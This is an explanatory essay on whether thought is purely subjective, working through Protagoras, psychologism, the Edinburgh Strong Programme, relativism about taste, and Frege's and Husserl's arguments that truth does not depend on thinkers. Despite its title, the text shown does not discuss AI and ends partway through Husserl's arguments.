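# Is human thought purely subjective? Objections from truth, reason and the world, and what they imply for judging AI beliefs

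## What it means to call a thought subjective or true

Subjectivism about thought is the view that a thought is only a fact about the person who thinks it, and that no thought is true or false independently of thinkers. Philosophers have debated this view and milder versions of it since ancient Greece.

An astronomer believes that a certain star is larger than the Sun. Her belief is a state of one person, and it will end when she forgets it or dies. The star is many light years away, and its only connection to her is the little light that reaches her from it. How can her belief be right or wrong about the star? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) uses the name "Representation Problem" for the task of explaining how beliefs come to be linked to states of affairs that do not depend on the mind. A subjectivist can reply that there is no such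 link to explain, and that "right" only ever means right by the astronomer's own standards. Whether this reply is plausible depends a good deal on which of its several meanings "subjective" has.

### Four senses of "subjective"

Someone who calls a belief subjective may mean any of these:

- some subject has it, and it could not exist without one;
- the subject formed it from a point of view;
- the subject's attitude makes it true;
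- nothing could ever correct it.

Suppose Anna sees water running down her window and believes that it is raining. The belief is hers much as a headache would be. In *Searle vs Lawson*, the philosopher John Searle calls such things "ontologically subjective" because pains, tickles and itches exist only insofar as some subject experiences them, unlike mountains and molecules.

Anna also has a point of view. What she believes depends on her position at that window, since "it is raining" means raining here and now. A man in Cairo who thinks at the same moment that it is not raining does not disagree with her. A. W. Moore discusses this sense of "subjective" in *One or Two Dogmas of Objectivism*, a critical notice of Thomas Nagel's book *The Last Word*. For Nagel, a belief is subjective if it contains an "I" or a "we", however well concealed. Moore points out that this kind of subjectivity does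 not count against a belief's truth. His belief that today is Friday is a disposition of his, and whether it is true depends on the day he has it.

Suppose the water on Anna's window came from a neighbour's garden hose. Then her belief that it is raining is false, and she can find out by opening the door. This one case is enough to show that when someone holds a belief from her own viewpoint, it doesn't follow that the belief is true because she thinks so, or that nobody can tell her otherwise.

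Searle distinguishes how statement-making exists from how a statement can be assessed. Writing after sixty years of teaching, he reports that intelligent undergraduates keep confusing the two. They argue that because every statement comes from a perspective and perspectives are subjective, each statement is true only for whoever makes it. But the statement that Rembrandt was born in 1606 is "epistemically objective", because its truth "can be settled as a matter of fact", while the claim that he was the greatest painter who ever lived is a matter of opinion.

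Searle's reply defeats that argument for relativism, though someone might still reach the same conclusion by a better one. His definition also fails to separate whether there is a fact from whether anyone can settle it. An example from the literature on realism is whether Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he drank the hemlock. Nobody will ever be able to correct a person who believes that he did, but it doesn't follow that believing it makes it true. Conversely, a belief can help make itself true and still be open to correction. Bertrand Russell, in *Truth and Falsehood* (1912), allows that a mind can make its own beliefs true when they concern future things within the believer's power, such as catching a train. A woman who believes she will catch her train may run for it because she believes it, but she may still miss it and find that she was wrong.

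There are more serious candidates for truths that attitudes create, such as Moore's example of the belief that a certain gesture is insulting. Its truth depends on social practices that people have created, and he thinks there might even be a case for saying that holding such beliefs helps create those practices. Even so, a tourist can be wrong about the gesture, because the practice belongs to many people and doesn't depend on the tourist's opinion alone.

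Crispin Wright has tried to state exactly what it would take for opinion to fix the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism*, by Alexander Miller, sets out his proposal. Suppose that people's judgements about whether a thing *x* has some property P always match the facts when the conditions for judging, C, are ideal:

If C holds, then (a suitable subject judges that *x* is P if and only if *x* is P).

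The match alone doesn't show whether the judgements track the facts, as a good thermometer tracks the temperature without setting it, or determine them. Wright accepts that they determine the facts only if four requirements are met. The match must be knowable a priori, without checking cases. C must be specified as more than "whatever it takes to get the answer right". Whether C holds must not already depend on which things are P. And there must be no better explanation of the match. Wright argues that colours and intentions pass this test. Rain looks like a poor candidate, since people get the rain right because drops are falling on them, and rain fills gutters even where nobody has an opinion about it. Wright makes the same point with a frozen pond. The ice sends goldfish to the bottom and brings a thermometer to zero, and nobody's belief that the pond is frozen contributes to either effect.

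### Act, content and object

"Anna's thought" can mean her thinking or what she thinks, and a good deal of confusion comes from not saying which. John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* (1843), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) reports, distinguishes the act, the content and the object of a judgement. The act is the mental event of thinking. The content is what the person thinks, in this case that it is raining. The object is what the thought is about, and for a whole judgement Mill took this to be the state of affairs that the content represents. Truth depends on the object. Propositions, Mill wrote, "are not assertions respecting our ideas of things, but assertions respecting the things themselves". (He did not keep to this everywhere, and elsewhere made logic a branch of psychology.)

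The Polish philosopher Kazimierz Twardowski wrote a book on the difference between content and object in 1894, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski* compares it with Gottlob Frege's distinction between the sense of an expression and the thing it refers to. An astronomer may think of a star as the Dog Star and also as the brightest star in the night sky, without realising that these are the same star. She then has two contents and one object. On Twardowski's view, an act is a real event with causes and effects, and a content is not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on him explain. Water on the glass caused Anna's act of believing, and that act sends her to look for an umbrella. Her husband can believe exactly what she believes, but his believing is a separate event.

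Everyone in this debate accepts that the act of thinking occurs in the subject. Subjectivists and their critics disagree about whether the content of a thought is true or false independently of the fact that someone is thinking it. The argument "thinking is an event in a person, so what we think is only about ourselves" moves from the act to its object, and it needs another premise to justify that step.

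False beliefs are a problem for the idea that a belief relates the believer to a single object. Russell's example is Othello, who falsely believes that Desdemona loves Cassio. If his belief were a relation between him and Desdemona's love for Cassio, that love would have to exist, and the belief would be true. So Russell took believing to be a relation that joins several terms at once: Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio. The order matters, because the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona has the same terms but is a different belief. Othello's belief is true if Desdemona, loving and Cassio, in that order, form a unity of their own, that is, if Desdemona does love Cassio. Otherwise it is false.

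Othello is part of the belief but not of what would make it true. Russell concludes that beliefs depend on minds for their existence but not for their truth. A reader can accept this conclusion while doubting the four-term analysis. Russell admitted that he could not logically refute the rival theory that there are objective falsehoods independent of any mind. He only thought it should be avoided if possible.

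He also grants the subjectivist that, in one sense, there is no truth without thinkers. A world of mere matter would contain facts, he says, but no truths or falsehoods, because it would contain no beliefs or statements that could be true or false. It does not follow that thinkers can choose which of their beliefs are true.

### Believed, justified, true

Russell's other example is the death of Charles I, who was executed on a scaffold in 1649. Because of that event, the belief that Charles died in his bed is false, and "no degree of vividness" in the belief, or care in arriving at it, can make it true. Vividness concerns how firmly a person believes something, and care concerns whether the person is justified, meaning they have good enough grounds, and both are different from truth. Frege drew part of this distinction by separating a claim's being true from someone's "taking-to-be-true".

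Anna's belief that it was raining was justified, because water on a window usually means rain, but it was false, because the water came from a hose. People overlook this combination most often. If her brother believed it was raining because his horoscope promised a wet day, and it happened to be pouring, his belief would be true but unjustified. Rain must also have fallen on that spot on many mornings about which nobody has ever believed anything.

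We find out whether Anna believes that it is raining by asking her or watching what she does. We judge whether she is justified by looking at her evidence and how she used it, and we check whether she is right by looking at the street. A subjectivist about thought has to say that looking at the street adds only more thoughts, which belong to whoever looks.

Justification does vary from person to person. Anna, at her window, has good grounds for thinking that it is raining, and the neighbour holding the hose has good grounds for thinking that it is not. People sometimes say that one thing is true for her and another is true for him. This is harmless if it means only that each has reasons, but it becomes subjectivism if it means that there is no further question of whether it is actually raining.

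A more careful thinker might define truth as coherence, the way a person's beliefs fit together, so that it depends on nothing outside them. Russell thought coherence was an important test of truth but a bad definition of it. A novelist with enough imagination could invent a past that fit everything now known but never happened. Also, two beliefs cohere only if both can be true together, and judging whether they can already requires the laws of logic, so the test of coherence cannot establish those laws.

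### Local and global subjectivism

Most people who say "that's subjective" are talking about food, films or morals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism*, by Maria Baghramian and J. Adam Carter, calls relativism local when it makes truth relative in one area, such as taste or ethics, but not in others, such as science. Global relativism covers every belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Relativism* notes that relativism becomes subjectivism when truth is relative to the individual person. Subjectivism about thought is global, and this report considers only that kind.

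David Hume described the local kind in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), part of which appears in *Readings in the History of Æsthetics*. He attributes it to "a species of philosophy" and does not simply endorse it. On this view "all sentiment is right", because a sentiment refers to nothing beyond itself, whereas judgements of the understanding refer to real matters of fact and so can be wrong. A further passage, quoted in Liberty Fund's *David Hume on the Perception of Beauty*, adds that a thousand different sentiments about the same object can all be right, since none of them represents what is really in the object. Someone can hold this view about beauty without being a subjectivist about the weather. Miller likewise thinks it possible to be a realist about tables and rocks and a non-realist about moral and aesthetic value.

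The local view seems to need some truths that are not subjective. Suppose that "coriander is foul" is short for "coriander is foul to me". When Ben says it, he makes a claim about himself, which is false if he secretly likes coriander. The philosopher Gideon Rosen, whose argument Miller reports, imagines an anthropologist who can reliably predict which jokes a certain group will find funny. For the anthropologist, what the group finds funny depends on minds only in the sense that it is a fact about the group's minds, and Rosen sees no reason to think such a fact is less than objective. If he is right, even someone who thinks humour is entirely subjective can accept that beliefs about people are true or false in the ordinary way.

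Disagreement over matters of taste, such as whether coriander is pleasant, therefore gives little support to the view that all thought is subjective, and refuting that view would not settle whether morals are subjective.

### Realism and anti-realism

Realism here means the view that what makes a belief true does not depend on anyone believing it or being able to find it out. A realist about the moon holds that the moon exists and is spherical whatever anyone says or thinks about it.

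Realists can claim this kind of independence while accepting that some things depend on people or their minds. A realist about tables can accept that carpenters make them. The taste of espresso depends on a mind if anything does, but if our descendants all came to dismiss conscious experience as an illusion, they would be mistaken, given that there is such experience.

Anti-realism, again as the word is used here, is the view that truth cannot outrun what someone could in principle recognise as true. It comes in several varieties, and none of them in this narrow sense makes truth a matter of one person's opinion. (Miller uses the word more widely, for any view that admits that the things in question exist and denies that they are independent of us.)

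Realists and anti-realists can agree that Anna was wrong about the rain, since anyone could have gone outside and checked, but they disagree about Socrates. The realist holds that he either sneezed that night or did not, and that one of the two beliefs is true although no one will ever know which. The anti-realist finds nothing in our use of the words that could show we grasp a truth of that kind.

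### Where the positions part

Four questions divide the subjectivist from the realist and the anti-realist, and sometimes divide those two from each other.

Subjectivism may refute itself. The claim that no thought is true independently of thinkers is itself a thought, so the subjectivist needs to say whether, and in what sense, it is true.

Upbringing, temperament and brain chemistry all help explain why people believe what they do, but none of them is a reason to think a belief is true. This raises the question of whether anyone can trust a belief that has non-rational causes.

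Anna's belief is about rain and the astronomer's is about a star. Something within each of them may be enough to give their beliefs this content, or it may also take some actual contact with rain and with stars.

Russell separated the question of what truth is from the question of how a person can test a belief, and he thought the second could have no completely satisfactory answer. Anna can open the door and look, but looking gives her another belief.

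## The case for treating thought as subjective

Versions of the view that truth depends on thinkers differ over whose thinking matters. Protagoras held that each person is the judge of what is true for them. Some nineteenth-century logicians argued that logic depends on the human mind, and a group of sociologists in Edinburgh later argued that standards of truth depend on communities. The most recent version comes from the philosophy of language and is much narrower in scope.

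### Protagoras and the wind

Protagoras, who taught argument in fifth-century Greece, opened a book called *Truth* with the claim that man is the measure of all things. The book is lost, and the fullest account of what he meant comes from an opponent, Plato, in *Theaetetus* (1921 translation). There, Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is perception. Socrates replies that Protagoras held the same view in other words when he said that things are for each person as they appear to that person.

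Socrates explains this with a wind. The same wind blows on two people, and one feels cold while the other does not. Is the wind cold in itself? He and Theaetetus agree to follow Protagoras and say that it is cold for the one who feels cold and not for the other. From there the reasoning goes:

1. The wind seems cold to one person and not to the other.
2. Where warmth and the like are concerned, seeming is the same thing as perceiving.
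3. As each person perceives a thing, so it is for that person.
4. So perception is always of what is, and cannot be false.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Socrates supports with a theory of perception on which nothing has a quality by itself. On this theory, a stone's whiteness arises when the stone and the eye meet, and is in neither of them. The same wine is sweet to Socrates when he is well and bitter when he is ill. It has no taste apart from a drinker because, as Plato has Socrates say, "to become sweet, but sweet to no one, is impossible". So if one person finds the wine sweet and another finds it bitter, each is describing a different quality that they helped to produce, and their reports don't conflict.

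Protagoras seems to have meant his doctrine to cover more than warmth, colour and taste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020), Plato indicates that it applied to all opinions and judgements, and Aristotle and Sextus Empiricus confirm this wider reading. In a speech on Protagoras's behalf, Socrates argues that nobody can think what is not, or think anything except what he feels, and that what he feels is always true. If judging is like tasting, then a man who judges an action to be unjust can no more be mistaken than a sick man who finds his food bitter. Likewise, whatever seems right and honourable to a state really is so for that state, for as long as it believes it.

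This appears to leave no room for expertise. Socrates asks why Protagoras didn't name a pig or a baboon as the measure of all things, and why anyone should pay him to teach. The reply in the speech is ingenious. A doctor does not correct the sick man's false taste, since he never had one. The doctor gives him drugs that change his condition, and then his food tastes pleasant. A teacher does with words what the doctor does with drugs. Wise people bring about appearances that are better than the old ones, Plato has Protagoras say, "but in no wise truer". A subjectivist can therefore keep doctors, schools and political argument, and explain what they are for without saying that anyone's beliefs become more accurate. (Plato goes on to argue that the doctrine refutes itself.)

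Scholars still dispute what "cold for me" means. MacFarlane (2024), in *Pinning Down Plato's Protagoras*, distinguishes three readings. On the first, the wind has two compatible properties, being cold to one person and being warm to another. On the second, each person perceives a private wind. On the third, the single claim that the wind is cold is true relative to one perceiver and false relative to the other. MacFarlane thinks the text counts against the second reading, because Socrates speaks of the same wind blowing on both people. MacFarlane cannot decide between the other two, partly because Plato had no technical term for the content of a judgement.

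If the wind has the property of being cold to Anna, then it is true without qualification that it has that property, and her husband would be wrong to deny it. Protagoras would then have made coldness relative, but not truth. He also doesn't have to deny that the wind exists. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, each person is the measure of how things present themselves, such as warm or cold, good or bad, but generally not of whether they exist.

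### Logic as a fact about the human mind

Psychologism is the view that the laws of logic are, or rest on, laws of human psychology. It would help Protagoras if logic only described how people think, because his critics need logic to argue against him. Philosophers debated psychologism most fiercely in the German-speaking world between 1890 and 1914, and both sides drew on John Stuart Mill.

Mill insisted that propositions are about things, not our ideas of them, but he wavered over how far logic depends on psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on psychologism finds three answers in his work. In one place he says that psychology merely analyses the process of reasoning, while logic supplies the rules for doing it correctly. In another he says that nobody can frame such rules without first understanding the mental process. By 1865 he was writing that the theoretical grounds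 of logic "are wholly borrowed from Psychology". Some readers interpret even that remark only as advice that logicians should know how people think if they want their rules to be useful.

Mill's account of the principle of non-contradiction, that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, is harder to read as a weaker claim. He called the principle one of our first and most familiar generalisations from experience. He thought it was originally founded on the fact that belief and disbelief are two mental states that exclude each other. Anna can test this by trying to believe that it is raining while also disbelieving it. Mill said that, in the present constitution of nature, an assertion that conflicts with the principle is "to us unbelievable". On this account, a law of logic is an extremely well confirmed fact about minds, and minds might have been different.

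Later writers gave more compact arguments. People at the time disputed whether anyone really held them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia considers it reasonable to credit the following one to Theodor Elsenhans (1897):

1. What finally shows a logical truth to be true is that it feels self-evident.
2. To feel that something is self-evident is to have an experience, which takes place in a human mind.
3. So logic studies a kind of human experience, and is part of psychology.

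Suppose Anna believes that if it is raining, the street is wet. She also believes that it is raining, so she concludes that the street is wet. If someone asks why this follows, she can offer a proof, but sooner or later she will accept a step simply because it seems evident to her. Neither she nor a professional logician has any further test to apply. To ask which steps are correct would then seem to be to ask when people find a step evident.

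Benno Erdmann (1892) argued from the limits of what we can conceive. (Johann Eduard Erdmann, who coined the word "psychologism" in 1870, was a different man.)

1. We cannot conceive of a logic other than our own.
2. The limits of what we can conceive are limits of our minds.
3. So logic is relative to the thinking of the human species, which psychology studies.

Erdmann thought that when we find a contradiction inconceivable, we learn something about ourselves, whereas most people conclude that there could not be a contradiction anywhere. We have only our own minds to think with, so we can't confirm from outside that beings of another kind would have to reason as we do. He concluded that the laws of logic have a "hypothetical necessity", meaning that they are necessary for creatures who think as humans do.

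Both arguments begin with how people think and end with a claim about what logic is, so they seem to be missing a step. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) identifies a conviction behind them, sometimes called the principle of immanence, that the only things a person knows directly are their own states of consciousness. Getting from "thinking is an event in a person" to "what we think is only about ourselves" also requires this kind of premise. Someone who accepts it can hardly treat logic as the study of anything outside the mind.

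Psychologism was also attractive because, if logic is about the thinker's own mind, nobody has to explain how thinkers gain access to it. Its opponents usually held that logic deals with abstract objects outside anyone's mind, so they had to explain how people come to know about them.

### The same causes for true and false beliefs

Theodor Lipps, another of the psychologistic logicians, wrote in 1893 that psychology has to explain knowledge and error in the same way. About eighty years later, Barry Barnes and David Bloor at the University of Edinburgh made a similar demand of sociology. Kusch reports in *Psychologism, History of* that many people had already seen "sociologism" as the successor to psychologism, although defenders of the sociology of knowledge have presented their work as protection against psychologism.

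Earlier sociologists had mostly left natural science alone. Karl Mannheim and Robert Merton exempted it from the social influences that they found in other kinds of belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* recounts. The philosopher Larry Laudan made a rule of this: sociologists may explain a belief only if its rational merits cannot. Barnes and Bloor rejected the exemption. Freedman (2005), in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, lists the four principles of their "Strong Programme":

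- causality: find out what caused people to hold a belief;
- impartiality: do this for true and false, rational and irrational beliefs alike;
- symmetry: use the same types of cause for all of them;
- reflexivity: apply the programme to sociology as well.

Suppose that one astronomer believes the Earth moves and another believes it stands still. Symmetry requires the sociologist to consider the same kinds of causes for both beliefs, including the teachers each astronomer trusted, their instruments, the colleagues they wanted to impress and their standards for a good observation. The sociologist therefore can't say that the evidence persuaded the first astronomer while his church persuaded the second. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), which *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes, Bloor says that causes other than social ones will naturally play a part too.

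A historian could adopt symmetry purely as a method and remain a realist, but Barnes and Bloor went further. In 1982 they wrote that it makes no sense to call a belief "really rational as distinct from merely locally accepted as such". On Freedman's reading, they hold that a community's consensus makes beliefs true or false, rational or irrational. On this view, there are good reasons and true beliefs within any culture, but the standards for them come from social life, much as standards of table manners do. Rational and irrational beliefs are therefore not two natural kinds, and Barnes and Bloor see no reason to explain them by different kinds of cause.

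In this reconstruction, the relativism supports the symmetry demand, not the other way round. Freedman accepts the relativism but denies that symmetry follows from it. She argues that a society may invent its own norms of reasoning, but a belief formed by following those norms still has a different sort of cause from one formed without considering them. So someone can accept one half of the programme without the other, and evidence that scientists' beliefs have social causes does not by itself establish that truth is local.

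Bloor described his position more cautiously in Briatte (2007), *Interview with David Bloor*. He defined relativism as the denial that any knowledge is absolute, meaning certain, unqualified and never in need of revision. He called "that might be true for you but it's not true for me" an appalling thing to say, and explicitly rejected subjectivism. Paul Boghossian, a critic, attributes to the programme the thesis that there are many equally valid ways of knowing the world. Bloor replied that symmetry requires "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs and presupposes a distinction between them. He also called it indefensible to read the programme as claiming that the material world and the evidence have no influence on scientists.

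A realist could agree with nearly all of this. Bloor says that scientific theories get some things right and others wrong, to varying degrees of approximation, and most realists believe this too. Only the 1982 claim makes truth depend on thinkers, specifically on a community of them.

### Truth relative to a standard

Philosophers of language often treat truth as relative to a possible world, a complete way that things might have been. "Coriander grows in Cairo" is true relative to some worlds and false relative to others. Since the early 2000s Max Kölbel, John MacFarlane and others have discussed adding another parameter, which for matters of taste is a standard of taste. The definition for one claim looks like this:

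"Coriander is foul" is true relative to a world *w* and a standard *s* if and only if coriander, as it is in *w*, counts as foul by *s*.

Suppose Ben hates coriander and Clara loves it. When Ben says "Coriander is foul", people in Clara's position tend to reply "No, it isn't". If Ben's sentence were short for "Coriander is foul to me", Clara could agree and add that she likes it. The relativist can take her denial at face value. Ben accepts and Clara rejects the same content, which is true relative to the actual world and Ben's standard, and false relative to the actual world and Clara's.

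Is Ben's belief accurate, then? MacFarlane separates two answers, which he states for perceptual appearances and which carry over to this case:

- Moderate relativism: a belief is accurate if its content is true relative to the person who holds it.
- Radical relativism: a belief is accurate, as assessed by some person X, if its content is true relative to X.

On the moderate view, Clara should say that coriander is not foul and that Ben's belief that it is foul is accurate. These claims sound odd together, but they are consistent. On the radical view, Clara and Ben should each call the other's belief inaccurate, and there is no absolute fact about which of them is right. MacFarlane calls this kind of accuracy "assessment-sensitive".

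The two views also differ about changes of mind. Suppose Ben thinks at twenty that coriander tastes bad, but comes to enjoy it at forty. A moderate relativist will say his earlier belief was accurate, because it fitted the standard he had then. A radical relativist will say that Ben at forty should judge that belief by the standard he has now, and so should say he used to be wrong.

Ben can still be wrong. Suppose he believes that tonight's soup is foul because he thinks it contains coriander. If it contains none and he would have liked it, his belief is false by his own standard. That standard determines only whether soup of that sort is foul, and what is in the soup doesn't depend on it.

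MacFarlane proposes this treatment for some areas of discourse, not all thought. One could write the definition for "it is raining" as well, but the standard of taste would not affect whether that sentence is true at a given place and time.

### How far each version reaches

Anna's mistake about the garden hose shows how the versions differ. If Protagoras's doctrine covers all judgement, then it was raining for Anna until she opened the door and not raining for her afterwards. Her new belief may have served her better, but it was no truer than the old one. This version is closest to subjectivism about thought, because it covers every judgement and nobody else's opinion can count against hers.

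Mill and Erdmann make the laws of logic depend on how humans as a species think. This affects every inference anyone draws, but Anna can still reason badly by human standards and be wrong about the weather. The rain itself becomes a matter of her own ideas only if one adds the principle of immanence and takes it to mean that her thoughts are only ever about those ideas.

On Barnes and Bloor's 1982 view, Anna was wrong by the standards her community uses to settle whether it is raining. The view covers physics as well as weather, and it gives her individual opinion no authority. A philosopher who thinks truth is relative only in areas such as taste will agree with the realist that Anna was simply wrong.

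## Frege and Husserl's case that truth does not depend on thinkers

The two best-known opponents of psychologism were Gottlob Frege, a German mathematician who helped to found modern logic, and Edmund Husserl, who later founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of how experience is structured. Frege attacked the psychological logicians from 1884 on, but few people noticed. Husserl at first supported psychologism, and Frege reviewed his first book harshly in 1894. By 1900 Husserl had changed his mind. In a later preface to Husserl's *Logical Investigations* (1900), Michael Dummett writes that its first volume, the *Prolegomena*, "came close to killing off" the influence of psychologism in German philosophy.

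### My theorem and your theorem

Frege's argument about sharing thoughts bears most directly on subjectivism. In *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), Frege (1918) uses "thought" to mean any content that can be true or false, rather than an act of thinking. Someone who asks whether the water is boiling has grasped the thought that it is, and someone who answers "yes" accepts the same thought as true.

Frege then asks whether thoughts are ideas. By "ideas" he means sense impressions, feelings, moods, wishes and everything else in a person's inner world except decisions. He imagines walking with a companion past a green meadow, and lists four ways in which ideas differ from things like the meadow:

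- nobody can see, touch, smell, taste or hear an idea;
- people have ideas, as part of what is in their consciousness;
- an idea needs someone to have it, whereas the meadow and its frogs are there whether or not anyone looks;
- no two people have the same idea.

The argument depends mostly on the last of these. Frege's companion is colour-blind and can't find a strawberry among its leaves. When Frege picks it, both men see the same strawberry, but each has only his own impression of it. To compare the two impressions, someone would need to have both in one consciousness, which Frege thinks is impossible.

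Constant (2003), in *Frege's Anti-Psychologism and the Problem of the Objectivity of Knowledge*, gives an example of an ordinary factual dispute that shows what follows. Two people are heating water in Denver, which is high above sea level. Anna, as we can call one of them, believes that the water will boil at 99°C. Ben believes that it won't boil below 100°C. Frege's reasoning applies to them like this:

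1. No two people have the same idea.
2. So if thoughts are ideas, the thought that Anna accepts is never one that Ben rejects.
3. Two people contradict each other only if one accepts the very thought that the other rejects.
4. So if thoughts are ideas, Anna and Ben do not contradict each other, and nor do any other two people.
5. But people do contradict each other.
6. So thoughts are not ideas.

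Frege argues that if thoughts were ideas, nobody could speak of *the* Pythagorean theorem, only of "my Pythagorean theorem" and "his Pythagorean theorem". The word "true" might become private and describe only something about the contents of one's own consciousness. People could not work on a shared science, because each would have a separate science made of his own ideas. Frege says that arguing about truth would then be as silly as two men arguing about whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket and has his own sense of "genuine".

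A subjectivist can reject premise 5, as Protagoras in effect did when he said the wind was cold for one person and not for another. This is harder to accept in the Denver example, where Anna and Ben both expect the thermometer to settle who is right, and whoever is wrong will probably give up a belief. If they were never talking about the same thing, it is hard to see why one reading should matter to both of them.

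Frege would still get most of what he wanted if, as a more moderate opponent might say, Anna and Ben had separate ideas of the same kind, like two copies of one newspaper. Ben would be rejecting the kind of thing Anna accepts, so their minds would have something in common that can be true or false.

In 1905 the psychologistic philosopher Wilhelm Jerusalem held that act and content are so closely bound together that every change in the act changes the content, and that species with very different minds would have no contents in common. But Anna's act of thinking on Tuesday differs from her act on Monday. If every such difference changed the content, she could never reject on Tuesday what she had accepted on Monday, and so could never change her mind. Jerusalem may still be right that some distant species would share no contents with us.

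Frege allows one exception to his claim that people can share thoughts. In his example, Dr Lauben thinks that he has been wounded. Frege holds that each person is presented to himself in a special way, so only Lauben can grasp the thought he has when he thinks of himself in that way. To tell other people, he has to use "I" in a sense that they can grasp too, such as "the person who is speaking to you now". The argument from disagreement therefore can't cover every thought, because nobody else can reject Lauben's. This doesn't help the subjectivist much, since Lauben is still wrong if he hasn't been wounded.

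A larger problem is that shared content doesn't establish realism. Relativists about taste grant that Ben and Clara share a content when they disagree about coriander. So Frege also has to show that the truth of a shared thought doesn't vary with who judges it.

### Can people think only about their own ideas?

The principle of immanence holds that a person directly knows only his own states of consciousness. This would block Frege's argument at the start, because his companion might be part of a dream. Frege takes this worry seriously and describes a physiologist who reasons his way to it. He begins with a tree that reflects light into an eye, where it stimulates a nerve. He then notices that a mirror can produce the same stimulation when there is no tree behind it, and that nearby lightning can make people seem to see flames by sending a current through their bodies. He decides that he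 experiences only the last stage of the process, and that the tree is an assumption. But then the light rays and nerves are assumptions too, and he has lost the evidence he started from.

This shows that the physiologist's argument for the principle is unstable, but the principle could still be true, so Frege also attacks it directly. If everything is an idea, then Frege himself is only a collection of impressions, including the tips of two polished boots, a waistcoat, some beard hairs and the blurred outline of a nose. This collection is no better a candidate for having the other ideas than his impression of a chair is. So nobody has any ideas, and since ideas need someone to have them, there are no ideas at all. Frege concludes that he is not one of his own ideas. When he judges that he is not in pain, he is therefore thinking about something that is not his idea, namely himself.

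Frege assumes that there can be no experience without someone who has it. A follower of Hume would deny this, because Hume thought the self was only a bundle of perceptions. Even if Frege is right, he has only shown that he can think about himself, not that there is a meadow. He claims only that this opens the way to recognising other people. But the psychologistic logicians needed the principle to hold without exception, so one exception defeats their inference.

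### Being true and being taken to be true

In the foreword to his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1893), Frege accuses the psychological logicians of confusing truth with taking-to-be-true. His example is that he is writing in his room on 13 July 1893 while the wind howls outside. If this is true, it stays true even if everyone later believes it is false. In the translation Constant quotes, Frege writes that "being true is quite different from being held as true", whether by one person, many or all.

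The confusion is easy to make because a "law of thought" can either describe what happens, like a law of nature, or prescribe what people ought to do, like a moral law. Frege thinks any true descriptive law also prescribes something, because we ought to think in line with what is true. But we have to be careful about what it prescribes.

Suppose psychologists discover that people often reason like this: if it is raining, the window is wet; the window is wet; so it is raining. Anna reasoned this way and was wrong, because the water came from her neighbour's hose. The discovery gives us a reason to believe that people reason this way, but not a reason to do so ourselves. Someone could add the instruction "think as people generally think", but following it would only mean conforming to existing habits, and we can't use it to judge whether those habits are good. Frege compares psychological laws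 of this kind to fashions, which have authority only at a certain time and place.

In *Der Gedanke*, Frege adds that error and superstition have causes just as knowledge does. People come to accept both falsehoods and truths according to psychological laws, so an account of how a belief arose can't replace a proof. Frege can therefore agree with Lipps and the Edinburgh sociologists about how to explain beliefs. He denies only that we could use such an explanation to determine which beliefs are true.

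Meixner explains in *Is Logic the Science of the Laws of Truth?* that Frege's laws of truth are descriptive, like laws of nature, and that prescriptions can be based on them, so Frege's distinction is not the one between "is" and "ought". Frege says that logic tells us how to think if we want to reach the truth, but Evnine objects in *Frege on the Relations between Logic and Thought* that logical reasoning from false beliefs can easily lead to more false beliefs. Evnine suggests that logic is about preserving truth instead. This fits Anna's case. Her reasoning was bad because both premises could be true when it wasn't raining, no matter how many people reason as she did.

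Frege also argues against Benno Erdmann's "hypothetical necessity". He says a psychological logician has to read "every object is identical with itself" as a claim about what people in 1893 cannot deny. Evnine thinks the date is unfair, because a scientist who says that gold is malleable doesn't mean only gold up to the day of her last experiment. But even without the date, the psychological reading turns a claim about objects into a claim about people.

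If we met beings who rejected our laws of logic, Erdmann could say that they had a different logic, whereas Frege would say that they were mad. Frege admits that he can't prove the most basic laws, since proofs have to end somewhere. He only insists that "our nature forces us to accept this" is not a proof either, because it explains why people believe a law and leaves open whether the law is correct. So Frege has not refuted Erdmann. But Erdmann's evidence is about what humans can and cannot conceive, and it doesn't support his conclusion about truth unless what is true is the same as what humans can conceive.

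### Husserl's arguments and the replies to them

A common objection to psychologism was that it is circular, because psychologists have to use logic. Husserl rejected this objection because psychologists can follow the laws of logic when they reason without using those laws as premises. Kusch's entry on psychologism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the arguments Husserl preferred and translates several of the replies. According to Kusch, some commentators objected that three of Husserl's arguments, those about vagueness, experience and minds, beg the question. Husserl's critique still has defenders, including Vargas (2026), who calls it a decisive intervention in *Logic, Science and Philosophy from the Husserlian Criticism of Psychologism*.

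The argument from vagueness goes:

1. If the rules of logic were based on psychological laws, they would all be as vague as those laws.
2. Not all rules of logic are vague.
3. So not all rules of logic are based on psychological laws.

Moritz Schlick, who later led the Vienna Circle of philosophers, replied in 1910 that one could equally well infer the opposite. Since inferences result from psychological processes and the rules of inference are exact, he argued, some psychological laws must be exact. Insisting that all psychological laws are vague assumes what Husserl was trying to prove. Schlick is right about this, because the vagueness of psychology in 1900 can't show that every law of the mind is vague. But his alternative requires people to actually think according to exact logical laws, and Anna's reasoning about the window suggests that they sometimes don't.

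Husserl's next argument is about how people know the laws:

1. If the laws of logic were psychological laws, people could know them only from experience, and only as more or less probable.
2. People know the laws of logic a priori and with certainty.
3. So the laws of logic are not psychological laws.

Gerardus Heymans, a Dutch psychologist and philosopher, rejected premise 2. He wrote that, for the time being, we can say only that "probably all human beings reject contradiction". We are more confident of this than of other psychological laws because we test it in our own thinking every hour of the day. Schlick instead attacked premise 1, arguing that someone who regards the principles of logic as exact laws of nature will deny that all laws of nature are merely probable.

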